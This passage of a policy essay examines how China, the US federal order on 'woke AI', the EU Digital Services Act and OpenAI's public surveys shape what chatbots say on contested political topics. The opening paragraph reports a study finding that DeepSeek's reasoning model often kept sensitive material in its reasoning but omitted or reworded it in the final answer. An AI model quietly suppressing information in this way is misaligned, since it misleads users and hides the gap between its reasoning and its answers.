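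*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), by Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara, looked for omissions that a user wouldn't notice. The researchers gave DeepSeek's reasoning model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer or reworded. The model tended to suppress references to government accountability and to civic mobilization, meaning people organizing to press for change, as in the kind of protest that King defended.

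These studies don't show that a company in a democracy would do the same. A Chinese company that ignores the rules risks losing its business, and those rules protect the government as much as relations between citizens. But the studies show how easily the language of unity can cover both aims. A developer who trained a model to protect "social stability" would need to state in writing that criticism of the government doesn't count as a threat to stability.

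### The United States

The US order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, takes nearly the opposite approach. It calls for models that tell the truth and favor no ideology, and it objects to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies on the ground that they put preferred outcomes ahead of truth. Opponents could make the same objection to training models to weigh cohesion. Companies can try to show that they comply with the order by using the tests of even-handedness they already run.

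The order applies to models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market. But a company that sells one model to everybody may train it to satisfy its strictest customer. The order also forbids developers from intentionally building in ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Training a model to weigh cohesion without telling users might well break that rule, though disclosure might be enough to comply. The budget office's guidance told agencies to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026 and to ask sellers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions.

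The order's neutrality is contested because the only ideology it names is DEI, and it lists systemic racism among the concepts it objects to building into models. King described a city where the laws, courts and police worked against black residents, which many people would now call systemic racism. A cautious contractor might train its model to avoid the term even when summarizing his letter. A government can thus influence what a model says about injustice by defining neutrality, much as it could by defining cohesion.

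### The European Union

The EU lets companies choose the wording but requires them to look for harm. Under the Digital Services Act, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits. The law also lists freedom of expression and media pluralism among the things they must protect. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

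Lawyers had debated whether the Digital Services Act covered chatbots, since it was written for services that host or find other people's content. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that a service can count as a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of returning links. The European Commission agreed on August 31, when it made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot to come under the law's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but doesn't always do so.

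It is less clear whether the duty covers an answer that ChatGPT writes without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there. The Commission doesn't appear to have separated the two functions, but it designated Snapchat only for its social network, not for its private messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. If it doesn't, whether the law covers an answer about immigrants and crime could depend on whether the model searched before writing it.

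The law doesn't define good civic discourse. OpenAI could try to meet its duty by testing whether ChatGPT treats political parties evenly, or it could go further and train the model to calm people down. The Commission would then decide whether that was enough. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers can request data from OpenAI to study these risks. This process is more open than China's, but a company and a regulator would still decide what counts as good civic discourse, without a public vote.

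### Asking the public

A company could instead ask people how they want a model to behave. OpenAI tried this in a survey it reported in August 2025. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant read 5 to 20 requests that people might reasonably want answered differently, and ranked four possible answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants also explained their rankings and scored lists of criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read.

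People agreed with that model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. So the overall figure is least informative about politics, where weighing cohesion would matter most. It may also be too high, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how the model interpreted the document.

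The survey led to at least one change on politics, which mostly clarified an existing rule. The Model Spec had allowed general persuasive political content. OpenAI (2025) reworded this to allow content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" and added that this holds whatever the topic, politician or party.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its ban because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for adults, which many participants supported, until it had done more research and product work.

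OpenAI explained that it refused tailored content because people had judged single answers without considering wider effects such as mass persuasion. That was a fair reason, but it means that a company that won't give its models a social goal overruled the public because of a social effect. It also means that a developer can't learn from such a survey whether to weigh cohesion.

The company also keeps the final decision. OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves changes. Public feedback is one source of proposals. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced in August that the company had clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That change could affect how a model answers someone who asks, "Why do immigrants commit so much crime?", and users learned of it after it was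 made.

### How averages hide disagreement

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) studied the criteria that OpenAI's participants had written and scored. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and many of the criteria conflicted. When a user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some participants wanted arguments on both sides so that the user could decide, while others wanted the model to take a clear, one-sided position.

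The researchers then made a shorter list for each request, with up to four popular criteria that didn't conflict. For basic income, they kept the arguments on both sides and dropped the demand for a verdict. They warn that the short lists often reflect the biases of the participants' dominant views.

In a follow-up with 982 people, individual participants preferred the answer that the short or full list scored higher a little over 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The same scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75 percent of comparisons. A developer who trained a model on these scores would therefore match the group's combined preferences noticeably better than those of its individual members.

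In one request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the short list, the model had to stay neutral and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A religious parent might feel that the majority had rewritten his beliefs, while a gay child in that family might welcome the affirmation. Both belong to groups that a majority somewhere has treated badly, so a rule to protect the minority doesn't settle what the model should write.

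### What a majority can settle for a minority

Suppose immigrants make up 10 percent of a country, and a company proposes that its model should describe immigrants' complaints about the police as "claims" but residents' complaints about immigrants as facts. If 60 percent of the native-born and 20 percent of immigrants approve, total support is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 percent

The proposal wins although most of the people it affects reject it. King offered two tests for whether a law is unjust. A law fails if a majority imposes it on a minority without binding itself by it, or if the minority had no part in making it because it was denied the vote. This proposal fails the first test because it treats the two groups' complaints differently. A rule that the model must judge everyone's complaints by the same standard would pass that test.

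King's second test is difficult for governments as well as companies, because immigrants who aren't citizens usually can't vote in national elections. A company can include them in a survey, which gives it one advantage over a parliament. But a sample of 1,000 people spread over 19 countries contains very few members of any small group. If a group has 10 members in the sample, the margin of error for its answers to a yes-or-no question is about 31 percentage points either way, so the company would have to deliberately recruit many more.

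How much a majority may decide should also depend on what the minority would lose. A majority can reasonably choose a model's default tone, because anyone who dislikes it can ask for another. It can't decide the facts. In a 2024 Pew survey, 57 percent of Americans said the large number of migrants arriving at the border was leading to more crime, but their opinion doesn't change the incarceration figures. A majority also shouldn't be able to stop a user from getting those figures, since she can't override an omission she doesn't know about. The order and emphasis of an answer fall between these cases, and the case for letting a majority set them weakens as it gets harder for a user to see what the model has done.

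People may also judge better when they have time and evidence. Ireland's government asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017. They heard from experts and campaigners over several weekends and recommended a change, which 66 percent of voters approved in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly could hear from immigrants, police officers and researchers before it proposed how a model should discuss crime. But the Irish assembly's authority came partly from the referendum. If a company can ignore an assembly's advice, the company still decides, so it would need to commit in advance to following the advice or explaining publicly why it hadn't.

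### One standard for several countries

A rule about the text of an answer would work fairly well across countries. "Don't show contempt for people because of the group they belong to" makes sense in Sweden, India and the United States, although graders would need to know the local insults. The usual measures of cohesion work poorly outside the United States because most were designed for American parties. A survey question about how warmly people feel toward Democrats and Republicans has no obvious equivalent in China, where one party rules, and in India or Belgium religion, caste or language may divide people more than party does.

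OpenAI has suggested that it might one day offer several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values. Separate national standards would respect local opinion, but they could set countries against each other. Suppose an Indian and a Pakistani each ask who is to blame for the conflict over Kashmir. Each country may be most united by its own account. If the model gave each person their own country's account, national surveys might show more cohesion in both countries while their people grew more hostile to each other. A single standard would avoid that, but one company, probably an American one, would then decide for both countries.

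Local law is one reason for a developer to have its model answer differently in different countries, and elected legislatures have more authority over a country's public life than a foreign company does. The 2025 Model Spec tells models to follow applicable local law within OpenAI's own limits. It also requires that when the law forces a model to leave something out, the model state in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. A user in a country that banned crime statistics by nationality would then at least know that the figures existed. A government that wants a subject forgotten is unlikely to allow such a notice, and if it forbade one, OpenAI would have to break its own rule or stop offering the product there.
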